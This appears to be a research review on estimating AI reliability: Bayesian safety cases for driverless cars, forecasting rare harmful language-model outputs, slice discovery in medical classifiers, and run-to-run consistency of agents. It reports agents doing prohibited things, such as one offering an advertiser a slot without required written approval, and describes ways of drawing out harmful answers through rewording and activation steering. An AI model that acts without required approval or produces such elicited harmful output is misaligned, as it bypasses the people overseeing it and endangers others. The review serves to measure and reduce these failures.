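A careful development process gives engineers some confidence in a system before it is used. Zhao and colleagues combine that confidence with test results using conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few assessors could defend a prior that detailed, and the result depends strongly on it when tests produce few or no failures. The conservative version requires one or two beliefs that an assessor can defend. Of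 all the priors consistent with those beliefs, it uses the one least favourable to the safety claim.

Suppose engineers want to show that a car's death rate is no worse than the human rate, and before any road tests they are 90% sure that it is at most a hundredth of the human rate. The least favourable prior puts the remaining 10% on a rate just above the human one, where an unsafe car is hardest to tell from a safe one. The odds that the car is no worse than human drivers then start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Zhao and colleagues calculate that 69 million miles without a death would be enough, compared with 275 million by the RAND method. If the engineers had been only 10% sure, the odds would start at 1 to 9, and the car would need 476 million miles without a death.

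The method can therefore require either less or more driving than the classical calculation. It becomes much stricter once people have died. With 43 deaths on record and 90% initial confidence, supporting a claim that the car is 20% safer than human drivers would require about 79 billion miles, compared with about 5 billion under the classical calculation. No amount of driving without deaths can support a claim stronger than the target the engineers started with.

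The method needs fewer test miles only because of the initial belief. If the engineers' 90% is too optimistic, so is the result, and a systematic error that nobody thought of would make the 90% too optimistic. One of the method's developers wrote in a December 2025 mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that strong claims "remain hard to prove" and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence people had before it.

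### Updates and changed conditions

According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a reliability claim only if they were run on the version of the software that the claim covers. This rule guards against faults that an update may introduce. But driverless cars receive updates while they are still accumulating miles, so a developer following the rule might never gather enough evidence about any version.

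Zhao and colleagues looked for a compromise. In their example, the old version has driven the 69 million miles it needed. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, those miles count in full and the new version needs none of its own. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million miles. If the assessor is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than twice as many as the old version.

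That last figure looks absurd, since the assessor seems to know more about the new version than about the old one at the same stage. But the calculation for the old version included the engineers' 90% confidence in its design, whereas this one uses only the weaker belief that the new version is probably no worse than its predecessor. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing the result with a fresh assessment of the new version.

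The same reasoning applies when the car stays the same and its surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, imagine a car that has driven through the winter and will now operate in summer, when 9% of scenarios are difficult instead of 14%. They assume an assessor who is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios provide as much evidence as about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the 10% doubt about whether winter evidence applies.

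### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Testers can often measure how close a language model came to failing, which is rarely possible with cars. For a given prompt x, the probability of failure p(x) might be one in a million, and a tester can estimate it without collecting a million answers.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such near misses to predict p(x) for the worst prompts a model will meet after release. They measure p(x) for each prompt in a small test set, take the ten highest values and extend the trend. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, −log p(x) for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a p(x) of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a p(x) of one in 10,000. In base 10, −log p(x) has fallen from 6 to 4, so each tenfold step multiplies it by two thirds.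 Two more steps bring it to about 2.7 and then 1.8, so the worst prompt in 100,000 should produce the failure about once in 60 attempts.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated prompts that asked several Claude models for instructions on making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p(x) among 10,000 to 90,000. For most of these experiments, p(x) was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out other harmful answers. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low more than twice as often.

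The experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test set, and both sets of prompts came from the same source, so Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift. Even without a shift, the forecast has the same weakness as the X-ray tests. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a kind of prompt that occurs once in 100 million. A test set of a million prompts would probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about 100. If the model's behaviour on common prompts reveals little about its behaviour on these rare ones, no method that uses only the common prompts can forecast the failures.

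Schwarzer and Niekum also found the problem in real data. They took chatbot users' prompts that had been marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They propose retraining the model so that its worst cases match the forecast. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, retraining reduced the squared forecast error about sixtyfold and also made the worst leaks far less likely. They trained models of at most 8 billion parameters, and they warn that a model trained to lower a risk score may do so without becoming safer.

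A failure can also be rare because the model seldom gives the bad answer to an ordinary prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74%. Most of the requests have a small but nonzero p(x), which testing one answer per request would have missed.

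Sampling 10,000 answers takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues estimate p(x) by importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. This gave similar estimates with one tenth to one twentieth as many samples. The method requires access to the model's weights and relies on another language model to judge which answers are harmful.

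The estimates also depended heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had each request rephrased 25 times without any attempt to trick the model. The most harmful rewording of one request about spreading xenophobia raised Llama's probability of a harmful answer from about one in 10 million to 28%. An estimate for one exact text may therefore be a poor predictor of what users will get when they ask the same thing in their own words.

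Importance sampling can also miss a kind of failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes under-coverage, where the altered model seldom produces some of the failures that the original would. The estimate then becomes unstable or collapses, even though the tester sees many other failures. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in very small models. Methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero. A method that recombined the models' internal activations avoided the zeros but tended to overestimate, which Parulekar and Liu consider the safer mistake when the harm would be catastrophic.

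*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes a sampling method that keeps the original model and concentrates on half-finished answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event, though it describes the field as still at an early stage. Even with better sampling, evaluators still need to specify the operational profile. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) found that estimates for severe behaviour varied substantially with both the distribution of prompts and the model.

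## Experiments on classifiers: finding the kinds of input that fail

Much of the experimental work on clustered errors concerns classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories), especially image classifiers. A trained classifier normally gives the same answer to the same image every time, so p(x) is 0 or 1 for every image and the classifier repeats its errors. The open question is whether the misclassified images share a feature that someone could recognise and act on.

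### Hidden stratification in medical imaging

A label in a medical dataset often covers several different conditions. "Lung cancer", for example, includes tumours that differ in appearance and in how dangerous they are. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) calls this hidden stratification. If nobody has labelled the subsets separately, the test score mostly reflects the common ones, and a model can do badly on a rare subset without anyone noticing.

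They tried three ways of finding such subsets. One was to have a radiologist label every subset in advance. A model that detected hip fractures found 98.1% of the 643 fractures in the data, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of the cervical ones (breaks in the neck of the thigh bone). Cervical fractures made up 13% of the total, but these rates imply that they were about seven of the roughly twelve the model missed.

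Another way was to look for a pattern in a model's mistakes. A radiologist did this with a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model had partly learned to recognise patients who had already been treated. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured the effect with the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random image with the condition than to a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, the overall figure mostly reflected how well the model did on treated patients, rather than on the untreated patients whose lives depend on a diagnosis.

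The last approach used an algorithm to group the test images by the model's internal activity. The researchers then compared the group with the most errors to the group with the fewest. Among the images of collapsed lungs, 17% of those in the high-error group showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group. The same algorithm produced no useful separation in a set of bone X-rays.

Labelling subsets in advance covers only those that the expert thought of, an auditor may overlook a rare pattern, and an algorithm can separate only images that its features distinguish. Subsets also overlap, which makes it hard to tell which feature matters. The mammography study *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* therefore accounted for the patient's breast density, race and age, and still found that a model was more likely to miss areas of architectural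 distortion, where breast tissue looks pulled out of shape.

### Slice discovery, step by step

Researchers have since developed algorithms that search for failing slices without labels, which they call slice discovery. A well-known example is the method that Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, tested on photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They define a failing slice by comparing it with everything outside it. Let ℓ be the score for one prediction, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model underperforms on a slice S if

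E[ℓ | x in S] < E[ℓ | x not in S] − ε

where ε is the smallest gap that matters. For the models they trained, they set ε at 10 percentage points of accuracy, so a slice with 84% accuracy would qualify if the model got 95% of the other inputs right. The slice must also be coherent, meaning that its members share a concept familiar to an expert in the field.

Suppose a classifier has to detect birds, and most of the birds in its training photographs appear against the sky. It may then report birds in photographs of empty sky. Domino looks for such a slice in three steps:

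1. **Embed.** A second network, trained on pictures and their captions, turns each photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding. It does the same for phrases, and places a photograph of the sky close to the word "sky".
2. **Group.** An algorithm sorts the photographs into groups whose members have similar embeddings, correct labels and predictions. The empty skies that the classifier mistook for birds should end up together.
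3. **Describe.** The method averages the embeddings in each group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. It then picks the phrase, out of thousands, that best matches what is left.

The grouping step has to balance content against error. If z is a photograph's embedding, y its correct label and ŷ the classifier's prediction, the algorithm fits groups j that make the observed photographs as probable as possible, using the product

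P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ

summed over the groups. With γ at zero, only the content of the photographs matters. With a very large γ, the algorithm would simply gather all the false alarms in one group and all the misses in another, whatever they showed.

To measure how well this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues needed models whose failing slices they already knew, so they created 1,235 test settings by making one slice rare in the training data, giving it many wrong labels, or linking the correct answer to an irrelevant feature. Some models were real, and others were simulations that made random errors outside the chosen slice. Domino found the slice in 36% of the settings, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. For photographs, the phrase it ranked first was the name of the slice or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

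Domino therefore missed the slice in nearly two thirds of settings that were certain to contain one. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give people "a false sense of security". Misses may occur because networks learn to ignore differences that seem irrelevant to their task. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), when failures come from the way a machine took the image, the embeddings may lack the information needed to group those images.

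### What people conclude from a slice

Someone has to interpret a slice before anyone can act on it. If engineers conclude that a car's detector misses stop signs in snow, they might delay selling the car in snowy regions, which would be pointless if snow was not the cause. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people interpret slices correctly. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and showed its failures to 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each student saw 12 sets of 20 photographs and wrote down what kind of photograph the model seemed to handle badly. Some sets came from Domino, some came from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and the rest were random samples of the model's errors.

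The researchers then looked for new photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 51% of those were correct. The proportion was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

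Descriptions of slices that looked coherent were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted a student's description, the description was right 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms disproportionately select errors. An algorithm might pick out 20 photographs of skiers in fog, most of them failures, even though the model does well on hundreds of other such photographs. Students who saw the same slice also often disagreed. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' slices, including one they described as broccoli on pizza.

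This was a small study of one model and five types of object, and radiologists might do better with X-rays than students did with these photographs. Still, it shows that a description needs to be checked on new images, however well it fits the images it was based on.

### Slices that look bad by chance

Anyone who examines enough slices will find some with high error rates, even if the errors have no pattern. Suppose a classifier's errors are scattered at random over 5% of all images, and a researcher checks 1,000 slices of 50 images each. About 12 of those slices will contain seven or more errors, an error rate of at least 14%. Slice discovery makes this worse because the algorithm uses the errors to form the groups. The remedy is to test each suspicious slice on images that weren't used to find it. If the errors were random, the error rate in those 12 slices would fall back to about 5%.

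*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. The study used a simplified version of Domino to find 15 groups in 22,263 images, then assigned a separate set of 22,281 images to those groups. It compared the model's performance on each group with its performance on all the other images. Fifteen independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one false alarm 54% of the time, so the study used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% by the number of comparisons.

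After the correction, accuracy still differed significantly from the rest in 11 of the 15 groups. It ranged from 61% to 92%, compared with 80% to 94% when the researchers grouped patients by recorded information such as age, sex, race, other diseases and the angle of the X-ray. As another check, they added a bright line and a hospital tag to some images to create failures with a known cause. The algorithm separated all four combinations of the two marks. But they had made the marks' effect strong, so this test was easier than finding most real failures would be.

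The algorithm took the model's predictions into account, and the group with 61% accuracy consists almost entirely of images that the model labelled as enlarged hearts. The model gave that label to 98% of the enlarged hearts in the group and 98% of the normal ones. The 61% therefore shows little more than how often the model was right when it reported an enlarged heart, which a hospital could calculate without slice discovery.

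The results are more worrying for a group made up largely of men with a high body mass index. The model's accuracy there was 89%, slightly above its overall 87%, but it detected only about 10% of the enlarged hearts. The margin of error is 10 percentage points, but even a detection rate of 20% would be poor. Accuracy was high because most people in the group had normal hearts, so a search based on accuracy alone would have missed this group.

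### Worst-group accuracy

Once researchers know the slices, they can report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever slice the model handles worst. A standard test uses Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023) explain in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* that 95% of the waterbirds in the training pictures appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land. The two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. A model that used only the background would get 95% of such pictures right, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero because it would get every waterbird on land and every landbird on water wrong.

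If the test set instead had equal numbers of pictures in each group, the model's average accuracy would drop to 50%, but its worst-group accuracy would still be zero. Unlike the average, worst-group accuracy doesn't depend on the operational profile, as long as the pictures within each group stay the same. It does depend on how people define the groups. Someone who sorted these pictures only by type of bird would find 95% accuracy for both types and miss the failure.

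Two models with almost the same average accuracy can differ in accuracy on their worst subject. In *Where Detectors Fail*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared programs that judge whether Chinese social media posts contain fake news. An existing program, DAMMFND, averaged 91.58% accuracy, and their own program averaged 91.63%. Across nine subjects, DAMMFND's lowest accuracy was 86.96%, on military news, while the new program's was 89.66%, on disasters. Another program, MMDFND, averaged 88.65% but ranged from 97.37% on military news to 75.00% on science.

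These figures for individual subjects are based on few posts. The full dataset has 9,074 posts, but only 339 are about military matters and 236 about science, and most of those would have been used for training. If Feng and colleagues kept a fifth of the posts for testing, one military post would change the score for that subject by about 1.5 percentage points. The 2.7-point gap between the two programs' worst subjects is therefore weak evidence by itself. Picking the lowest of nine uncertain figures also tends to make a program look worse than it is, for the same reason that searching many slices produces false alarms.

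### Repairing the worst groups

Collecting more examples of whatever was rare does not always even out a classifier's errors. Feng and colleagues built a new dataset with similar numbers of posts on each subject and measured how unevenly each program's errors fell across subjects. This unevenness dropped by 37.7% in their own program but barely changed in DAMMFND. It also dropped in MMDFND, but remained much higher than in their program.

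Other methods change how a model learns. Group DRO gives more weight during training to groups on which the model is doing badly. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer, on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five methods when examples were scarce and the misleading cue was very strong, as is often the case in medicine.

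Both Group DRO and deep feature reweighting need someone to label which group each image belongs to. Delzer and Bender found that an automatic labelling tool struggled when the smallest groups were very small. Small groups also limit the repair, because if only ten waterbirds on land are available, a balanced set for the four groups can contain just 40 pictures. Choosing between repaired models was also unreliable, because the data set aside for this contained so few examples from the groups that mattered.

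The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender had helped to develop earlier. It alters an image just enough to change the model's answer, and an expert then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. Suppose a model learns to recognise smiles but relies on a watermark that appears on many smiling faces. The method might strengthen the watermark on an unsmiling face so that the model classifies it as smiling. The expert says the person still isn't smiling, so the altered image is added to the training set, labelled "not smiling". The method doesn't require group labels and can create examples for a group that has no examples. But it needs an expert's time, and researchers often use an unbiased model instead to make large experiments practical.

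Repairs based on slices found by an algorithm are at an early stage. Bissoto and colleagues found a group in which many patients had pacemakers and applied Group DRO to it. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on enlarged and normal hearts, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% for patients with pacemakers. This gain is small, and it is uncertain because they had pacemaker labels for only 200 test images.

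### Pooled test data from a new hospital

Testing a model at a second hospital can fail to expose its reliance on misleading cues if the results pool different kinds of cases. In many such tests, the models that do best on data like their training data also do best on the new data. Researchers have often taken this as a sign that the models rely little on cues that work only in the original setting, but *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that pooling can produce the same pattern.

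Suppose model A is more accurate than model B at the first hospital. For three quarters of the patients at the second hospital, A is right 70% of the time and B 72%. For the remaining quarter, A is right 95% of the time and B 65%. Overall, A scores about 76% and B about 70%, so A appears to be the better choice even though it is less accurate for the group that includes most patients.

Salaudeen and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,800 models that judge whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality. They trained the models on four collections of X-rays and tested them on a fifth. Across all 71,433 images in the fifth, the correlation between the models' accuracy on the original four collections and their accuracy on the new one was 0.86. The researchers then used an algorithm to search for a subset of the new images that made the correlation as negative as possible. It found 55,000 images,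 77% of the total, for which the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on the original data tended to do worse on these images.

An algorithm that searches for a negative correlation might find one by chance, so they measured the correlation on models not used in the search. It was still negative, though weaker, even when those models had a different type of network. Randomly chosen images kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero. These checks show that the pattern extends to other models, but they used the same images, so they don't show whether it extends to new patients. The size of the effect also varied. In PACS, a set of drawings and photographs, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of the images.

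### Failures outside any describable slice

These experiments do not establish what share of a classifier's failures fall outside any describable slice. Eyuboglu and colleagues built their test settings from existing labels, so every slice they asked Domino to find already had a name. The 36% success rate therefore does not measure how often real failures belong to a slice that can be named. By a rough calculation, the hip fracture model would have missed about six fractures in total instead of twelve if it had missed cervical fractures no more often than others. The location of the fracture thus explains around half of the misses, and some of the rest may have been subtle fractures, but twelve cases are too few to generalise from.

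Researchers can find some groups of failures without being able to describe what the inputs have in common. Bissoto and colleagues had unusually detailed records, but one of their 15 groups wasn't strongly linked to anything in them. Two other groups had similar records, but the share of enlarged hearts that the model detected was 24 percentage points higher in one than in the other. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that models can use features that people can't see or put into words, and cite evidence that AI systems can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, though nobody has identified how. A hospital can sometimes act on a group without a description. Bissoto and colleagues' algorithm can assign a new X-ray to a group without knowing the diagnosis, so the hospital could send every image in a poorly handled group to a specialist.

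Other slices are missing from the test data, so sorting that data can't reveal them. Zhang and HaoChen's team tried to get around this by testing image classifiers with sentences instead of pictures. Because a shared embedding places a picture near its caption, a classifier that takes embeddings as input can respond to "a photo of a waterbird on land" much as it would to the photograph. The method found known classifier weaknesses on three image datasets, but it can test only combinations of features that someone has thought to list.

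For language models, a slice may depend on how often a fact appeared in the training data, which users can't see. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews evidence that models are less accurate about rare facts and that average scores conceal this. In one study it cites, open-source models failed to identify about 60% of the rare diseases in patients' records, even when the prompt included the relevant symptoms.

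## Experiments with repeated runs: do language models and agents fail the same way twice?

Unlike most image classifiers, language models and agents can get the same input right in one run and wrong in the next. Agents are systems that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as searching the web or editing files. Researchers estimate p(x) by running the same task many times from the same starting point. They can then separate the tasks the system fails every time from those it fails only sometimes.

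Two measures summarise the results. The first, pass@k, is the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k runs, and the second, pass^k, is the share that it solves in all k. If the runs are independent,

pass@k = 1 − E[p(x)ᵏ]

pass^k = E[(1 − p(x))ᵏ]

where E is the average over tasks. With one run, both equal the ordinary success rate. With more runs, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, but only because of tasks with a p(x) between 0 and 1. The X-ray program that misreads a random 1% of images has a pass@3 of 99.9999% and a pass^3 of 97.0%. The program that always misses one rare disease scores 99% on both.

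A programmer who can test code automatically may let a model try ten times and keep the version that works, so pass@10 is the figure that matters. An agent that emails customers can't undo its bad runs, so pass^k is more relevant.

The ordinary success rate hides this difference. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails on specific tasks from one that fails at random equally often. They propose a separate consistency score. If an agent solves a task in a share s of its runs, its score on that task is (2s − 1)², and its overall score is the average over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. In terms of the average error rate m and ρ, which measures how strongly failures recur on the same inputs, the overall score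 works out as

consistency = 1 − 4m(1 − m)(1 − ρ)

The score therefore depends on accuracy as well as on ρ. The X-ray program with purely random errors would score 0.96, because it fails so rarely that its runs seldom disagree. The score is most useful for comparing agents that succeed about equally often.

### Agents that solve a task once and then fail it

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 100 simulated workdays. The agent takes a job in a small organisation and deals with emails, chat messages and files, while another language model plays its colleagues. Each workday has a list of requirements for what the agent must or must not do, and a run passes only if the agent meets all of them. The best agent, OpenAI's Astra 6.2 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 68.2% of single runs. On the 94 tasks with three graded runs, it solved 84.0% at least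 once and 50.0% every time. It therefore solved 34.0% of these tasks in some runs but not others, and never solved 16.0%.

If the agent's errors were purely random, with a 68.2% chance of passing each task on each run, it would have solved about 97% of tasks at least once and 32% every time. If its errors were purely systematic, both figures would have been about 68%. The real results are roughly halfway between these two cases. A task with a mixed record over three runs has different outcomes in two of its three pairs of runs, so outcomes differed in about 23% of all pairs. Purely random errors would have made them differ in 43%, so ρ is 1 − 23/43, or about 0.5.

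In one of the tasks with mixed results, the agent acts as a programming director at a television station. A network broadcast displaces a programme that an advertiser has paid to appear in, and the agent must not offer the advertiser another slot until the sales manager agrees in writing. The agent did everything correctly in one run but offered a slot without approval in the other two. In one of those two, it later tried to withdraw the offer. In 16 of the 32 tasks with mixed results, the agent did something the task prohibited in at least one failing run.

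Some of this variation comes from the simulated colleagues, who word their replies differently each time. Little comes from the language model that grades the runs. It graded 1,057 runs three times each and gave the same verdict all three times on 98.1% of them. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development, so agents might do better on a typical workday.

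The gap is even larger with ten runs per task. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, studied agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. An agent based on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. In another part of the study, the same agent succeeded in 57.6% of single runs. If it had a 57.6% chance of success on every task, it would have solved almost all of them at least once in ten runs, but only 0.4% in all ten.

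Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, calculated ρ directly. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional assignments. The variance of the scores, which include partial credit, was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task, so ρ was 0.143/(0.143 + 0.040), or 0.78. The agent solved 24 tasks at least once and 12 of them every time. These published counts imply a ρ of at least 0.73 when each run is scored only as a pass or a failure.

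| Study | Runs per task | Solved at least once | Solved every time | Mixed results | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barres and colleagues, Astra 6.2 | 3 | 84.0% | 50.0% | 34.0% | 16.0% |
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, agent based on GPT-5 | 10 | about 78% | about 36% | about 42% | about 22% |
| Sediqin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 27.6% | 13.8% | 13.8% | 72.4% |

These results, together with other researchers' values of 0.4 to 0.6 for mathematics problems and 0.74 for coding problems, put ρ between about 0.4 and 0.8. Errors in these tests are therefore partly random and partly systematic. But ρ depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the model. A test with many impossible tasks and many trivial ones will produce a high ρ for almost any agent. In the Agents' Last Exam experiment, the agent failed every run of nearly three quarters of the tasks, which helps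 explain the high value there.

Estimates of consistency can also change from one set of runs to the next. In the 87-task experiment, 25.3% of tasks moved between failure, partial success and full success. When Sediqin and colleagues ran the same model again on 50 of those tasks, 23 (46.0%) did, compared with the 13 or so they had expected.

Newer models are not clearly more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times each on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. Consistency was low for all of them, and the latest models did not reliably improve on both sets. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can attempt a task in more ways. Across runs, agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order.

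### Why the same task turns out differently

Language models usually pick each word partly at random. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested whether removing this randomness would make three smaller models more consistent. They set the temperature to 0 and used software that prevents the batch-size effect found by Thinking Machines. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. Each model still solved fewer tasks all three times than it did in a typical single run. The computer screen can still change slightly between runs, and removing randomness can also lock a model into a bad choice.

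Clearer instructions helped more consistently. Many tasks did not specify what counted as success, so an agent might interpret them correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next. After the researchers rewrote the instructions to make the criteria explicit, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for the GPT-5 agent, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi 2.5. Failures that vary between runs can therefore still have a recurring cause in the task, such as an ambiguous instruction that an agent sometimes interprets correctly.

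A longer task also gives an agent more opportunities to fail. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task (a constant hazard rate). The model measures a task's length by the time a person would need for it. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks, and 80% of tasks that take about 19 minutes.

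In the strictest form of this model, an agent is equally likely to fail any task of the same length, so errors among those tasks are purely random. The CoworkerBench results would fit this model only if the amount of work differed greatly between simulated days. If the days were equally long, the best agent should have failed all three runs on about 3% of tasks, but it did so on 16%. Some tasks are probably harder for reasons other than length.

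### The Hot Mess of AI

The most ambitious claim about repeated runs comes from a project in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether highly capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal at all. They split a model's error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

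Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the fraction of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = (sum of variance over all questions) / (sum of error over all questions)

The measure is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistake every time and 1 if its errors cancel out on average. Statisticians usually calculate bias and variance by training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead ran the same trained model repeatedly, at least 30 times per question in most experiments.

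The calculation is simplest for programming tasks, where automated tests check the agent's code. Suppose the code passes a certain test in 70% of runs, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The error is the average squared distance from 1, which is 0.3. The squared bias is (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Error-incoherence is 0.21/0.3, or 0.7, the same as the pass rate. Over many equally weighted tests, it works out as

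error-incoherence = (1 − m)(1 − ρ)

This is the chance that a second run passes a test that the first run failed. It falls as ρ rises, but it also depends on the error rate. A program with purely random errors scores 0.99 if it fails 1% of the time and 0.5 if it fails half the time.

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version based on probabilities. The error is the average of −log f(c), where f(c) is the probability the model gives the correct answer c in one run. The squared bias is −log f̄(c), where f̄ is the geometric mean of the probabilities from all the runs, rescaled to add up to 1. The variance is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) from f̄ to the individual runs.

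The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all of which reason in writing before they answer. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 programming tasks (SWE-bench Verified), and questions such as whether a model would want to avoid being switched off. For the science and general knowledge questions, the researchers also varied the worked examples placed before the question. In those experiments, x is the question alone, not the full text the model received.

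Their most consistent finding was that error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer and on programming tasks where the agent took more actions. They found this pattern in every model they tested.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. It also rose with size on the hardest questions in the Gemma 3 family, but not in the Llama 3 family on the general knowledge test. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than size did.

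Two other findings suggested that more capable systems are more incoherent. In a survey of 15 people, some participants ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so variance made up more of their remaining error. These networks ran without randomness, and the variation came from starting at different points, so this experiment does not show whether a model fails the same way twice on the same input.

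Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody intended. They give the example of an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They offer two reasons. Training a language model to pursue a goal steadily may be no easier than giving it the right goal, and small deviations build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them.

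Averaging repeated answers is one way to correct random errors. In an experiment with o4-mini, averaging answers in groups reduced variance in proportion to the size of the group but left bias unchanged. But an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file cannot average several attempts.

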